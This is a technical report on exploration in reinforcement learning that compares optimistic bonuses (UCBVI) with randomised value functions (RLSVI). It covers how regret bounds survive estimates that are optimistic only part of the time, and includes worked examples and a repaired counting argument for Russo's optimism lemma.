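# Exploration with randomised value functions: how an estimate that is optimistic only some of the time can still bound regret

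## The learning problem and the always-optimistic solution

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in an environment whose rules they do not know at the start. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, moves to a new state and acts again. Its data come only from its own choices, so it has to explore. An action that looked poor on three tries may still be the best one available, and the agent can find this out only by trying it more.

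Most exploration methods with a mathematical guarantee rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent estimates how much reward each action leads to, adds a bonus that is large where data are scarce, and acts as if the inflated numbers were true. With randomised value functions, a newer alternative, the agent adds random noise to its estimates, or to the data behind them, and acts greedily on the result, so its estimate is too high in some episodes and too low in others. Regret proofs for the randomised method keep most of the optimistic proof but have to replace one step.

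### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, written here in roughly the notation of *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Russo, 2019). Each episode lasts $H$ steps and begins in the same state $s_1$. At step $h$ the agent is in one of $S$ states, picks one of $A$ actions, collects a reward between 0 and 1 with mean $R_h(s,a)$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. The agent knows $S$, $A$ and $H$ but not $R$ or $P$.

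A policy $\pi$ prescribes an action $\pi_h(s)$ for every state at every step. Its value $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s$. The quantity $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together, with $V^\pi_{H+1}=0$:

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = R_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V^\pi_h(s) = Q^\pi_h(s,\pi_h(s)).$$

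The optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$ satisfy the same recursion with $V^*_h(s)=\max_a Q^*_h(s,a)$. An agent that knew $R$ and $P$ could compute them by working backwards from the last step, and then act optimally by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$.

The agent has to work from counts instead. Let $n_k(h,s,a)$ be the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$. Let $\hat R$ be the average reward over those visits, and $\hat P$ the fraction of them that led to each next state. Together, $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ form the empirical model.

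Regret measures how much the ignorance costs. If the agent plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, then after $K$ episodes

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_1(s_1) \Big).$$

With $T=KH$ total steps, regret cannot exceed $T$. An agent that stops improving before it reaches the optimum has regret proportional to $T$. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ means the average shortfall per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

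### Why random actions are not enough

The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with some small probability, takes a uniformly random one. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, gave a small example in which it performs badly. The example has $N$ states in a row, and the agent starts at the left end with $N-1$ steps to take. Moving left always succeeds, while moving right succeeds with probability $1-1/N$ and otherwise takes the agent left. Only the rightmost state gives a reward, which is 1. Going right at every step has an expected reward of $p^*=(1-1/N)^{N-1}$, a little over a third for large $N$, and every other policy gets no reward.

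Until the agent first reaches the far end, all its estimates are zero, so the actions tie and epsilon-greedy chooses between them by coin flip. The chance of choosing "right" $N-1$ times in a row, and of every move succeeding, is $p^*\,2^{-(N-1)}$ per episode. With 20 states, the first reward takes about 1.4 million episodes on average, and with 30 states about 1.4 billion. Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random with probabilities that rise with their estimates, fails in the same way.

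*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates a table of $Q$ estimates after each step. With epsilon-greedy exploration and estimates that start at zero, its regret is at least of order $\min\{T, A^{H/2}\}$. Starting at zero matters because high initial estimates are already a form of optimism.

To solve the chain, an agent must commit to a whole sequence of moves that yield little reward or information until the last. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this deep exploration in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. An agent with a bonus needs no extra mechanism to do it. The untried action at the far end carries a large bonus, and the Bellman recursion passes that bonus back, step by step, to the start of the chain, where it raises the estimated value of "right".

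### Splitting the regret of one episode

Suppose that before episode $k$ the agent computes some estimate $V_{k,h}$ of the optimal value and plays the policy $\pi_k$ that is greedy for it. Adding and subtracting the estimate at the starting state gives

$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_1(s_1) = \underbrace{V^*_1(s_1) - V_{k,1}(s_1)}_{\text{pessimism term}} + \underbrace{V_{k,1}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_1(s_1)}_{\text{estimation term}}.$$

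This is an identity, true for any estimate however bad. Its use is that the two terms behave very differently as data arrive.

The estimation term compares the value the agent predicted for its own policy with the policy's actual value. The agent then plays that policy, so it collects data where the prediction could be off, and this data corrects estimates that are too high. The pessimism term involves the optimal policy, which the agent may never play. As Russo points out, if an unlucky sample makes a good state look bad, the agent will avoid that state and so never gather the data that would correct the mistake.

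### The optimistic proof

Optimistic algorithms deal with the pessimism term by making sure it is never positive. The argument here follows UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the algorithm of Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, except that transitions may differ from step to step. Fix a failure probability $\delta$, let $L=\ln(2HSAK/\delta)$, and define the bonus

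$$b_k(h,s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{L}{n_k(h,s,a)}}.$$

Starting from $V_{k,H+1}=0$, the agent works backwards through

$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; \hat R_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{k,h+1}(s') + b_k(h,s,a)\Big\}, \qquad V_{k,h}(s)=\max_a Q_{k,h}(s,a),$$

with $Q_{k,h}=H$ for anything it has never tried. From here on $\hat P V$ is short for the sum over next states, and $PV$ for the same sum under the true probabilities.

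**The bonus covers the error.** Each visit to $(h,s,a)$ yields a reward plus a next state $s'$, and hence one sample of $r+V^*_{h+1}(s')$. That sample lies between 0 and $H$ and has mean $Q^*_h(s,a)$. Because $V^*$ is a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality applies: it limits how far an average of independent samples in a given range can stray from its mean. Adding up the failure probabilities over all steps, states, actions and possible counts, one finds that with probability at least $1-\delta$

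$$\big|\hat R_h + \hat P_h V^*_{h+1} - Q^*_h\big| \le b_k \quad\text{for every } (h,s,a) \text{ and every } k.$$

**The estimate is never too low.** Suppose $V_{k,h+1}\ge V^*_{h+1}$ in every state, as is trivially true at $H+1$, where both are zero. Then either the cap applies and $Q_{k,h}=H\ge Q^*_h$, or

$$Q_{k,h} \ge \hat R_h + \hat P_h V^*_{h+1} + b_k \ge Q^*_h.$$

So $V_{k,h}\ge V^*_h$, and by induction this holds at every step back to step 1. The pessimism term is therefore at most zero, and we can drop it from an upper bound on regret.

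**The estimation term is a sum of bonuses.** Write $g_h = V_{k,h}-V^{\pi_k}_h$ for the gap at step $h$. Subtracting the Bellman equation of $\pi_k$ from the definition of $Q_{k,h}$, at the state the agent visits and the action it takes, gives

$$g_h \le b_k + \big(\hat R_h+\hat P_hV^*_{h+1}-Q^*_h\big) + (\hat P_h-P_h)(V_{k,h+1}-V^*_{h+1}) + P_h\,g_{h+1}.$$

The bracket is at most another $b_k$. The product after it is the awkward part. The agent computed $V_{k,h+1}$ from much the same data as $\hat P_h$, so the samples are no longer independent of the function that averages them, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Earlier analyses bounded the product by $H$ times the total error in $\hat P_h$, which costs an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ in the regret. Azar and colleagues instead treat each next state separately with Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of a variable's variance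 as well as its range. For a numerical constant $c$ they arrive at a bound of the form

$$(\hat P_h-P_h)(V_{k,h+1}-V^*_{h+1}) \le \frac1H P_h\,g_{h+1} + \frac{c\,SH^2L}{n_k}.$$

Hence $g_h \le 2b_k + cSH^2L/n_k + (1+1/H)\,P_h\,g_{h+1}$. Applying this inequality at each step of an episode multiplies the errors by at most $(1+1/H)^H<e$, so the estimation term is at most $e$ times the expected sum of $2b_k+cSH^2L/n_k$ along the states the agent visits.

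**Counting visits gives the square root.** Over all episodes, a triple $(h,s,a)$ with $n$ visits contributes at most $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n\le 2\sqrt n$ to the sum of $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, apart from its first visit, which costs at most $H$. There are $HSA$ triples and $T$ visits to share among them, and the total is largest when the visits spread evenly. So

$$\sum_{k,h} 2b_k \;\le\; 4H\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{HSA\cdot T} \;=\; 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{SATL}.$$

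The $1/n_k$ terms sum to a quantity that grows only logarithmically in $T$, and the randomness of the next states adds a term of order $H\sqrt T$. The regret is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. When the transitions are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data across steps and needs only $SA$ counters. The regret then falls to order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, the rate Azar and colleagues prove for this kind of bonus.

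A bonus built on the empirical variance of the next value removes a further $\sqrt H$. The bonus above treats the next value as if it could vary across the whole range from 0 to $H$ at every step, which allows for a total variance of order $H\cdot H^2$ over an episode. But the variances of the next value along an episode add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Optimism is harder to prove with the variance-based bonus because the empirical variance of the inflated estimate can be smaller than that of $V^*$, so the algorithm needs an additional bonus to cover the difference.

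The constants in these bonuses visibly affect regret. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, shrank the leading part of the variance-based bonus by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and regret in their simulations fell by a factor of about 1.9. They also report that the original regret bound was missing a factor of $e$, the $e$ from the step above.

### The rates to beat

In tabular problems, UCBVI with the variance-based bonus has regret of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ when transitions do not depend on the step, provided $T\ge H^3S^3A$ and $SA\ge H$. Step-dependent transitions add a factor of $\sqrt H$, so the optimistic benchmark is then $H\sqrt{SAT}$. Drago and colleagues note that MVP, a more recent optimistic algorithm, does not require $T$ to be large, though it did much worse than UCBVI in their experiments.

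No algorithm can do better than $H\sqrt{SAT}$ in the step-dependent case, except in constants and logarithms. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete proof. (Its $T$ counts episodes, so the bound appears there as $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$.) In the hard environment used for the proof, the agent chooses how long to wait in a starting state, then walks down a tree of states to a leaf and takes an action. Every combination of step, leaf and action leads to a rewarding state with probability one half, except for one combination with a slightly higher probability. Finding it is like finding the best of about $HSA$ slot machines, where a win is worth on the order of $H$. Over $K$ plays the unavoidable loss is of order $H\sqrt{HSAK}=H\sqrt{SAT}$.

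Tables are useless when there are too many states to visit each one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the optimistic benchmark for this case, LSVI-UCB, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume that each state and action has a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in it. The bonus becomes $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ accumulates the features seen so far and $\beta$ is of order $dH$. Since $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective number of visits in the direction $\phi$, the bonus is again a constant over the square root of a count. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, with no dependence on $S$ or $A$. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, later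 reached the best possible rate up to logarithms with a variance-based bonus. Their first version constructed the optimistic estimate incorrectly, and other researchers found the flaw and showed how to repair it.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

All of these bounds are on worst-case regret, meaning they hold for every environment of the given size. The earliest guarantees for randomised value functions were instead on Bayesian regret, the average over environments drawn from a prior distribution. In 2014, Osband and colleagues proved an expected regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ when the transition probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over probability vectors. They described this bound as matching the worst-case lower bound. In their longer 2017 paper, they say the two are not directly comparable, because the lower bound concerns the maximum over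 environments and may not hold for an average.

A worst-case bound implies the same bound under any prior, but a Bayesian bound allows very high regret in environments that the prior makes rare. Russo worries that hard problems are extremely unlikely under the Dirichlet prior in question. For example, a typical draw from a Dirichlet prior with equal weights spreads each transition over many next states, so an agent can stumble almost anywhere within a few steps. Such a prior would almost never produce a chain of 20 states that an agent can cross only by an unbroken run of right moves. Osband and colleagues defend averaging over a prior, arguing that designing for the worst case tends to produce algorithms that are too cautious in representative environments. From here on, this report focuses on worst-case bounds because optimistic algorithms already have them.

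When the agent adds Gaussian noise in place of the bonus, as the algorithm RLSVI does, the identity that splits the regret still holds, but $V_{k,h}\ge V^*_h$ is no longer guaranteed. The optimistic proof used that inequality to drop the pessimism term, which was at most zero, and to control the awkward product, whose bound requires $V_{k,h+1}-V^*_{h+1}$ to lie between zero and the gap $g_{h+1}$. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, name the loss of this guarantee as the main obstacle to reusing the optimistic analysis, which only has to control errors in one direction. Losing control of the product affects the final rate, but without a new way to bound the pessimism term when the estimate is too low, the proof gives no regret bound at all.

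## Adding Gaussian noise to value estimates

Randomised least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI, plans backwards from the last step, as UCBVI does. It adds random noise to a copy of its data instead of adding a bonus, then treats the resulting value estimates as correct. Osband and colleagues introduced it in a 2014 paper. Russo analysed the tabular version below.

### The algorithm

The agent keeps every transition, sorted by step. A record $(s,a,r,s')$ means it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and moved to $s'$. The designer picks a noise variance $\beta$. Before each episode, the agent does the following.

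1. Copy the data and add an independent draw $w$ from $N(0,\beta)$ to each recorded reward.
2. For every step, state and action, draw a random prior value $\tilde Q_h(s,a)$ from $N(0,\beta)$.
3. Set $Q_{H+1}=0$. Then, for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, choose the table $Q_h$ that minimises
$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(Q_h(s,a)-r-w-\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)^2+\sum_{s,a}\Big(Q_h(s,a)-\tilde Q_h(s,a)\Big)^2 .$$
4. Play the action with the highest $Q_h$ at every step of the episode, and record the new transitions.
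5. Discard the noise and the prior values, and go back to step 1 with the original data plus the new records.

The first sum is an ordinary least-squares fit, in which each record supplies one noisy target for $Q_h(s,a)$. The second sum pulls each entry towards its random prior value with the weight of one extra observation.

### Noisy data and noisy rewards are the same thing

Each squared error involves only one entry of the table, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each state and action. Take a pair that the agent has visited $n$ times at step $h$. Let $y_i=r_i+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s_i',a')$ be the clean target from the $i$-th visit, $w_i$ its noise and $\tilde\theta$ the prior value. The entry $\theta$ has to minimise $\sum_i(\theta-y_i-w_i)^2+(\theta-\tilde\theta)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

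$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i+\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i+\tilde\theta\Big).$$

The second bracket holds $n+1$ independent Gaussians of variance $\beta$, so it has variance $(n+1)\beta$. Dividing by $n+1$ divides the variance by $(n+1)^2$ and leaves $\beta/(n+1)$. The first term is the average target, which is the Bellman update under the empirical model. So, given $Q_{h+1}$,

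$$Q_h(s,a)\sim N\Big(\hat R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a'),\;\frac{\beta}{n+1}\Big).$$

The agent could therefore leave its data unchanged, add one draw from $N(0,\beta/(n+1))$ to each mean reward in the empirical model, and plan as usual. The equivalence is exact only if $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ divide by $n+1$ rather than $n$, which Agrawal, Chen and Jiang (2021) address explicitly in *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*. The transition probabilities then add up to $n/(n+1)$, and the missing probability goes to an extra state that the agent never leaves and where it earns nothing. Russo divides by $n$, and the difference shrinks as visits accumulate.

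Adding noise to the mean rewards takes only $HSA$ draws per episode and is much easier to analyse than adding noise to the data. It also makes the comparison with optimism clear. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes UCBVI as adding a deterministic bonus to each mean reward and RLSVI as adding a Gaussian draw. The bonus and the typical size of the noise both shrink like one over the square root of the visit count, but the noise is negative half the time. Adding noise to the data, however, needs no visit counts, so a designer can use it with any method that fits a value function to data, including a neural network.

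### An example with two steps

In this example, each episode has two steps. From the start, "left" always leads to state $x$ and "right" to state $y$. State $x$ offers one action, and state $y$ offers "up" and "down". The first step gives no reward, and the second gives a reward of 0 or 1. After 26 episodes, the agent has gone left 15 times and received a reward of 1 in 8 of those episodes. It has gone right 11 times, choosing "up" 8 times, with a reward of 1 in 3 of them, and "down" 3 times, with a reward of 1 in one of them.

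If we add no noise and divide by $n+1$, the second-step estimates are $8/16=0.50$ for $x$, $3/9=0.33$ for "up" and $1/4=0.25$ for "down". Passing these back to the start gives 0.47 for "left" and 0.31 for "right". The agent goes left and will keep going left as long as $x$ succeeds about half the time, so it will never find out whether one success in three was typical of "down" or bad luck.

We add noise with $\beta=1$, which is far smaller than the proofs require but keeps the arithmetic readable. The table shows one set of draws. Its right half repeats the calculation for an agent with ten times the data, the same success rates, and the same five standard normal draws scaled to the smaller standard deviations. Entries are rounded.

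| Step and action | $n$ | Before noise | Noise | $Q$ | $n$ (×10) | Before noise | Noise | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in $x$ | 15 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 150 | 0.53 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| 2, in $y$, up | 8 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 80 | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| 2, in $y$, down | 3 | 0.25 | +0.60 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.32 | +0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1, left | 15 | 0.38 | +0.05 | 0.43 | 150 | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.51 |
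| 1, right | 11 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 0.63 | 110 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

With 26 episodes of data, the agent plays "right" and then "down". The noise at the first step favoured "left", but the large positive draw on "down" raised the value of $y$, and the backward recursion carried that increase to the start. The agent therefore observes its least-tried action a fourth time. With 260 episodes, the same random draws change the estimates too little to affect the choice, and the agent plays "left".

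Over many draws, the agent goes right in about half of episodes at the smaller sample size and about three in ten at the larger one. This decline follows from the counts, so nobody has to schedule it. Taking the maximum over actions also pushes estimates upwards. At the smaller sample size, the estimated value of $y$ averages about 0.53, although neither action's estimate averages more than 0.33, because the agent always takes the action with the higher noisy estimate. The maximum also makes the final estimate at the start non-Gaussian, even though each table entry is Gaussian given the entries for the next step.

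### Why the noise goes on values and not on actions

Epsilon-greedy also adds randomness, but to the action at each step. In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem they call deep-sea exploration. A diver starts at the top left of an $N\times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and the diver reaches it only by moving right $N$ times in a row. Each of those moves gives a reward of $-0.01/N$.

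An agent that acts on its best guess never goes to the chest, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip carries a penalty. Random actions fail here as they do on the earlier chain. They reach the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode, so for $N=50$ they need over a quadrillion episodes on average. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure and finds out within $N$ episodes. It needs several because it also has to learn which action moves right in each cell. An agent that draws a plausible value function before each episode assumes treasure only half the time, so it needs up to $2N$ episodes on average. The randomised agent has no advantage over the optimistic one here and can take twice as long, but its learning time doesn't grow exponentially with $N$.

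Another weakness of action noise is that an epsilon-greedy agent keeps trying an action at the same rate however strong the evidence that it is bad. If the noise is added to the action's value estimate instead, it shrinks with every visit.

### Why the agent draws once per episode

An agent that redrew its values at every step would lose most of this benefit. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a chain of states that runs $N$ steps in each direction from the start. One end has a reward, and the agent initially considers both ends equally likely to have it. If the agent draws one hypothesis and keeps it for the episode, it walks straight to one end and learns which end has the reward. If it redraws at every step, it moves left or right at random and needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to reach either end. The gap is this extreme because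 the agent already knows everything else about the chain. In simulations with a vaguer starting belief, redrawing at every step was still worse, but by less, and the gap grew with the length of the chain. Drawing once also takes less computation, since the agent plans only once per episode. An earlier algorithm by Dearden and colleagues (1998) also explored by sampling value functions but resampled at every step, so, as Osband and colleagues note, it does not perform deep exploration.

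A similar problem can arise during planning. In Russo's setting, each step has its own records and so its own noise. When the environment follows the same rules at every step, the agent pools its data and uses each record many times as it plans backwards. Osband and colleagues stress that it must then use the same noise for a given record each time. With fresh noise at each stage of planning, an uncertain action would look good at some stages and bad at others. These errors would partly cancel as the agent planned back to the start, so its value estimate there would be less likely to be optimistic.

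### Why the prior value has to be random

The prior draw $\tilde\theta$ has the weight of only one observation, but it supplies all the noise in the estimate of an untried action. If we replace it with a fixed zero, the noise in an estimate has variance $n\beta/(n+1)^2$ instead of $\beta/(n+1)$. After one visit that is $\beta/4$ instead of $\beta/2$. For an untried action it is zero, because there are no recorded rewards to perturb. The estimate then stays at zero until the agent tries the action, even though this is the action it knows least about. In the first episode every estimate is zero, so the algorithm explores no better than it would by choosing actions at random.

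The statistical bootstrap can replace Gaussian noise as the source of randomness. It resamples the records with replacement, needs no choice of $\beta$, and adapts to rewards that are noisier in some states than in others. But if every recorded reward is zero, every resampled reward is zero too. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that a group of neural networks trained this way may therefore learn to predict zero everywhere if the agent has not yet found any reward. The paper proposes adding a fixed random network to each trained one and fitting the sum to the data. The sums agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because the random networks differ, so at least one of them usually rates an unvisited state highly enough for the agent to visit it.

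### Thompson sampling and the missing likelihood

RLSVI imitates an idea from 1933, when William Thompson proposed choosing between uncertain options by drawing one hypothesis at random from current beliefs and acting as if it were true. The probability of choosing an option then equals the probability, under those beliefs, that it is the best. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed the direct extension to Markov decision processes. The agent starts with a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before each episode it draws one complete environment from the posterior, computes the optimal policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends.

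Under this method, the expected pessimism term is exactly zero because, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution and therefore the same expected optimal value. Only the estimation term remains, which gives a Bayesian regret bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for any prior. The argument depends on averaging over environments as well as over the agent's draws. In one fixed environment, only the agent's draws are random, so the average optimal value of the samples need not equal the true optimal value.

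Posterior sampling requires the agent to maintain a distribution over whole environments and solve each one it samples, which is hard when there are many states. RLSVI instead samples value functions directly, by a noisy regression that resembles Bayesian inference. If $\theta$ has prior $N(0,\beta)$ and each $y_i$ is an observation of $\theta$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\beta$, then the posterior is $N\big(\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i y_i,\frac{\beta}{n+1}\big)$, the same distribution that the noisy regression produces.

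The identity also holds with features. Suppose $y=X\theta+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $v$ and the prior is $\theta\sim N(0,\lambda I)$, and let $M=X^\top X/v+I/\lambda$. The fit to perturbed data is $M^{-1}\big(X^\top(y+z)/v+\tilde\theta/\lambda\big)$, with $z\sim N(0,vI)$ and $\tilde\theta\sim N(0,\lambda I)$. Its covariance is $M^{-1}MM^{-1}=M^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. The 2014 version of RLSVI computed this matrix and sampled from the Gaussian directly, but fitting to perturbed data gives the same distribution without computing the matrix.

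But the $y_i$ in RLSVI are not observations of the optimal value. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and as Russo explains, a value function does not supply one. An action with value 0.5 might give a reward of 0.5 every time, or a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. These two environments have the same value function but would produce very different data.

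Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, raise further objections to the Gaussian model behind RLSVI and its relatives. Each target contains the current estimate of the next value, so the supposed likelihood changes whenever that estimate does. Fixing the noise variance in advance is unrealistic in all but the simplest problems, and it is unclear whether the resulting distribution converges to the optimal value. They build a proper likelihood from the Bellman equation, but this requires the agent to know the form of the reward noise, and either to know the transition probabilities for a state and action beforehand or to learn them on trying that action. Without further approximation, the amount of computation also grows with the square of the amount of data.

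*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) offers a more charitable reading. A target built from the current estimate is a noisy sample of one Bellman update applied to that estimate, so the regression yields a genuine posterior over the update, not over the value function. The tabular formula fits this reading well, since each $Q_h(s,a)$ is Gaussian only given $Q_{h+1}$.

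Osband and colleagues proved their Bayesian regret bound by showing that, with enough noise, RLSVI's estimates are "stochastically optimistic" for the true values under a Dirichlet prior, meaning that $\mathbb E[u(Q_{k,h})]\ge\mathbb E[u(Q^*_h)]$ for every convex increasing function $u$. The bound therefore does not require RLSVI to match a true posterior. Taking $u$ to be the identity makes the expected pessimism term at most zero, but again only on average over environments. Russo's worst-case proof uses only the fact that each estimate is an empirical Bellman update plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\beta/(n+1)$. This removes the Bayesian interpretation, so $\beta$ no longer has to describe beliefs and the designer can choose whatever value the proof requires.

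## Choosing the noise so that optimism has a constant probability

An exploration bonus must exceed the estimation error every time. Zero-mean noise cannot do this, so the designer chooses noise large enough to exceed the error in a fixed share of episodes, however much data the agent has. The required size of the noise depends on the tail of the Gaussian distribution.

### One uncertain number

Suppose an agent's estimate of some quantity is too low by at most $b$, and the agent adds noise $w\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$. The result is at least as large as the truth whenever $w\ge b$, so

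$$\mathbb P(\text{optimistic}) \;\ge\; \mathbb P(w\ge b) \;=\; \Phi(-b/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. This is an anti-concentration bound: it guarantees that a random variable exceeds its mean by a given amount at least so often. Hoeffding's inequality is a concentration bound and limits how often that can happen. Optimistic proofs use only concentration, while proofs for randomised value functions need both.

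The probability of an optimistic draw depends only on the ratio of noise to error. If each episode has an independent chance $p$ of an optimistic draw, the mean wait for one is $1/p$ episodes.

| $\sigma/b$ | Probability of optimism, at least | Mean wait, at most (episodes) | Wait × $\sigma/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.023 | 44 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 0.0013 | 741 | 247 |

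Halving the noise from $b$ to $b/2$ makes the wait seven times longer, and at $b/4$ it is over 30,000 episodes. Raising the noise above $b$ helps little, because the guaranteed probability of optimism stays below one half however large the noise is, and more noise makes the estimates worse. The last column roughly measures this trade-off, because the regret bound contains a term that behaves like the noise multiplied by the wait. The product is smallest, at about 5.9, when $\sigma$ is about $1.3b$. Setting $\sigma=b$ is nearly as good and makes the algebra simpler.

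The ratio must also hold as data accumulate. The error after $n$ visits shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the noise has to shrink at the same rate. If the noise shrank like $1/n$ instead, and matched $b$ after one visit, it would be only a third of the current $b$ after nine visits, and the guaranteed chance of optimism would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.0013. RLSVI avoids this by using a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta/(n+1)}$.

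The idea of aiming for a fixed probability comes from work on linear bandits, one-step problems where the agent picks a vector $x$ and receives the reward $x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise, with $\theta^*$ unknown. Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, perturb the least-squares estimate of $\theta^*$ with a random vector $\eta$, scaled to the size and shape of the confidence region. To ensure that the agent explores far enough, they require $u^\top\eta$ to be at least 1 with some fixed probability $p$ in every direction $u$ of length one. To keep it from exploring too far, they also require the length of $\eta$ to be, with high probability, at most of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms. A standard Gaussian vector meets both conditions with $p=\Phi(-1)$, because $u^\top\eta$ is standard normal in every direction. A uniform draw from a ball of radius $\sqrt d$ also meets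 them, so the noise need not come from a Bayesian posterior. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with agents that learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, follows the same argument to control the pessimism term.

### From one number to a whole episode

In a Markov decision process, the estimated value of the starting state has to be optimistic, and this estimate combines errors and noise from many states and steps. Russo showed how large to make the noise in this case, and the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* calls the resulting optimism lemma the key technical contribution of the proof.

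**Limiting the error.** The proof measures the error of the empirical model by how far it misjudges one Bellman update of the true optimal value function:

$$\varepsilon_k(h,s,a) = \hat R_h(s,a)-R_h(s,a) + (\hat P_h-P_h)V^*_{h+1}(s,a).$$

The model is accurate enough if, for every step, state and action,

$$|\varepsilon_k(h,s,a)| \le b_k(h,s,a), \qquad b_k(h,s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2HSAk)}{n_k(h,s,a)+1}}.$$

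This $b_k$ is the UCBVI bonus with a slightly different logarithm and $n_k+1$ in place of $n_k$. The models that satisfy the inequality form the confidence set around the true environment. The set limits the sum of the errors in the transition probabilities, weighted by $V^*$, without directly limiting each error. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly, as in the UCBVI proof. The agent cannot tell whether its model is in the set because it does not know $V^*$, but only the proof uses the set.

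How often does the model fall outside? Russo's lemma puts the expected number of such episodes, over an endless run, at no more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The printed proof falls short of this. It bounds the probability that the inequality ever fails, and a bound of 1.64 on a probability is empty. A direct count gives a result that is nearly as good. Let $\Lambda=\ln(2HSAk)$ and take a triple $(h,s,a)$ with $n$ earlier visits. If $n+1\le\Lambda$, then $b_k\ge H$ and the inequality cannot fail. Otherwise, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of failure to

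$$2e^{-2n\Lambda/(n+1)} \;\le\; \frac{2e^2}{(2HSAk)^2}.$$

Summing this over $HSA$ triples and fewer than $k$ possible counts bounds the probability of a failure in episode $k$ by $e^2/(2HSAk)$. Over $K$ episodes, the expected number of failures is at most $e^2(1+\ln K)/(2HSA)$, which is about 0.27 with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes. Each failure adds at most $H$ to the regret, so the repair does not change the final rate.

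Agrawal and colleagues divide by $n+1$ in their empirical model, so they must allow for an extra bias of up to $H/(n+1)$ in each estimate. Their version of the lemma has $2006HSA$ in place of $\pi^2/6$. Its proof has the same gap, and the same counting argument closes it with a larger constant.

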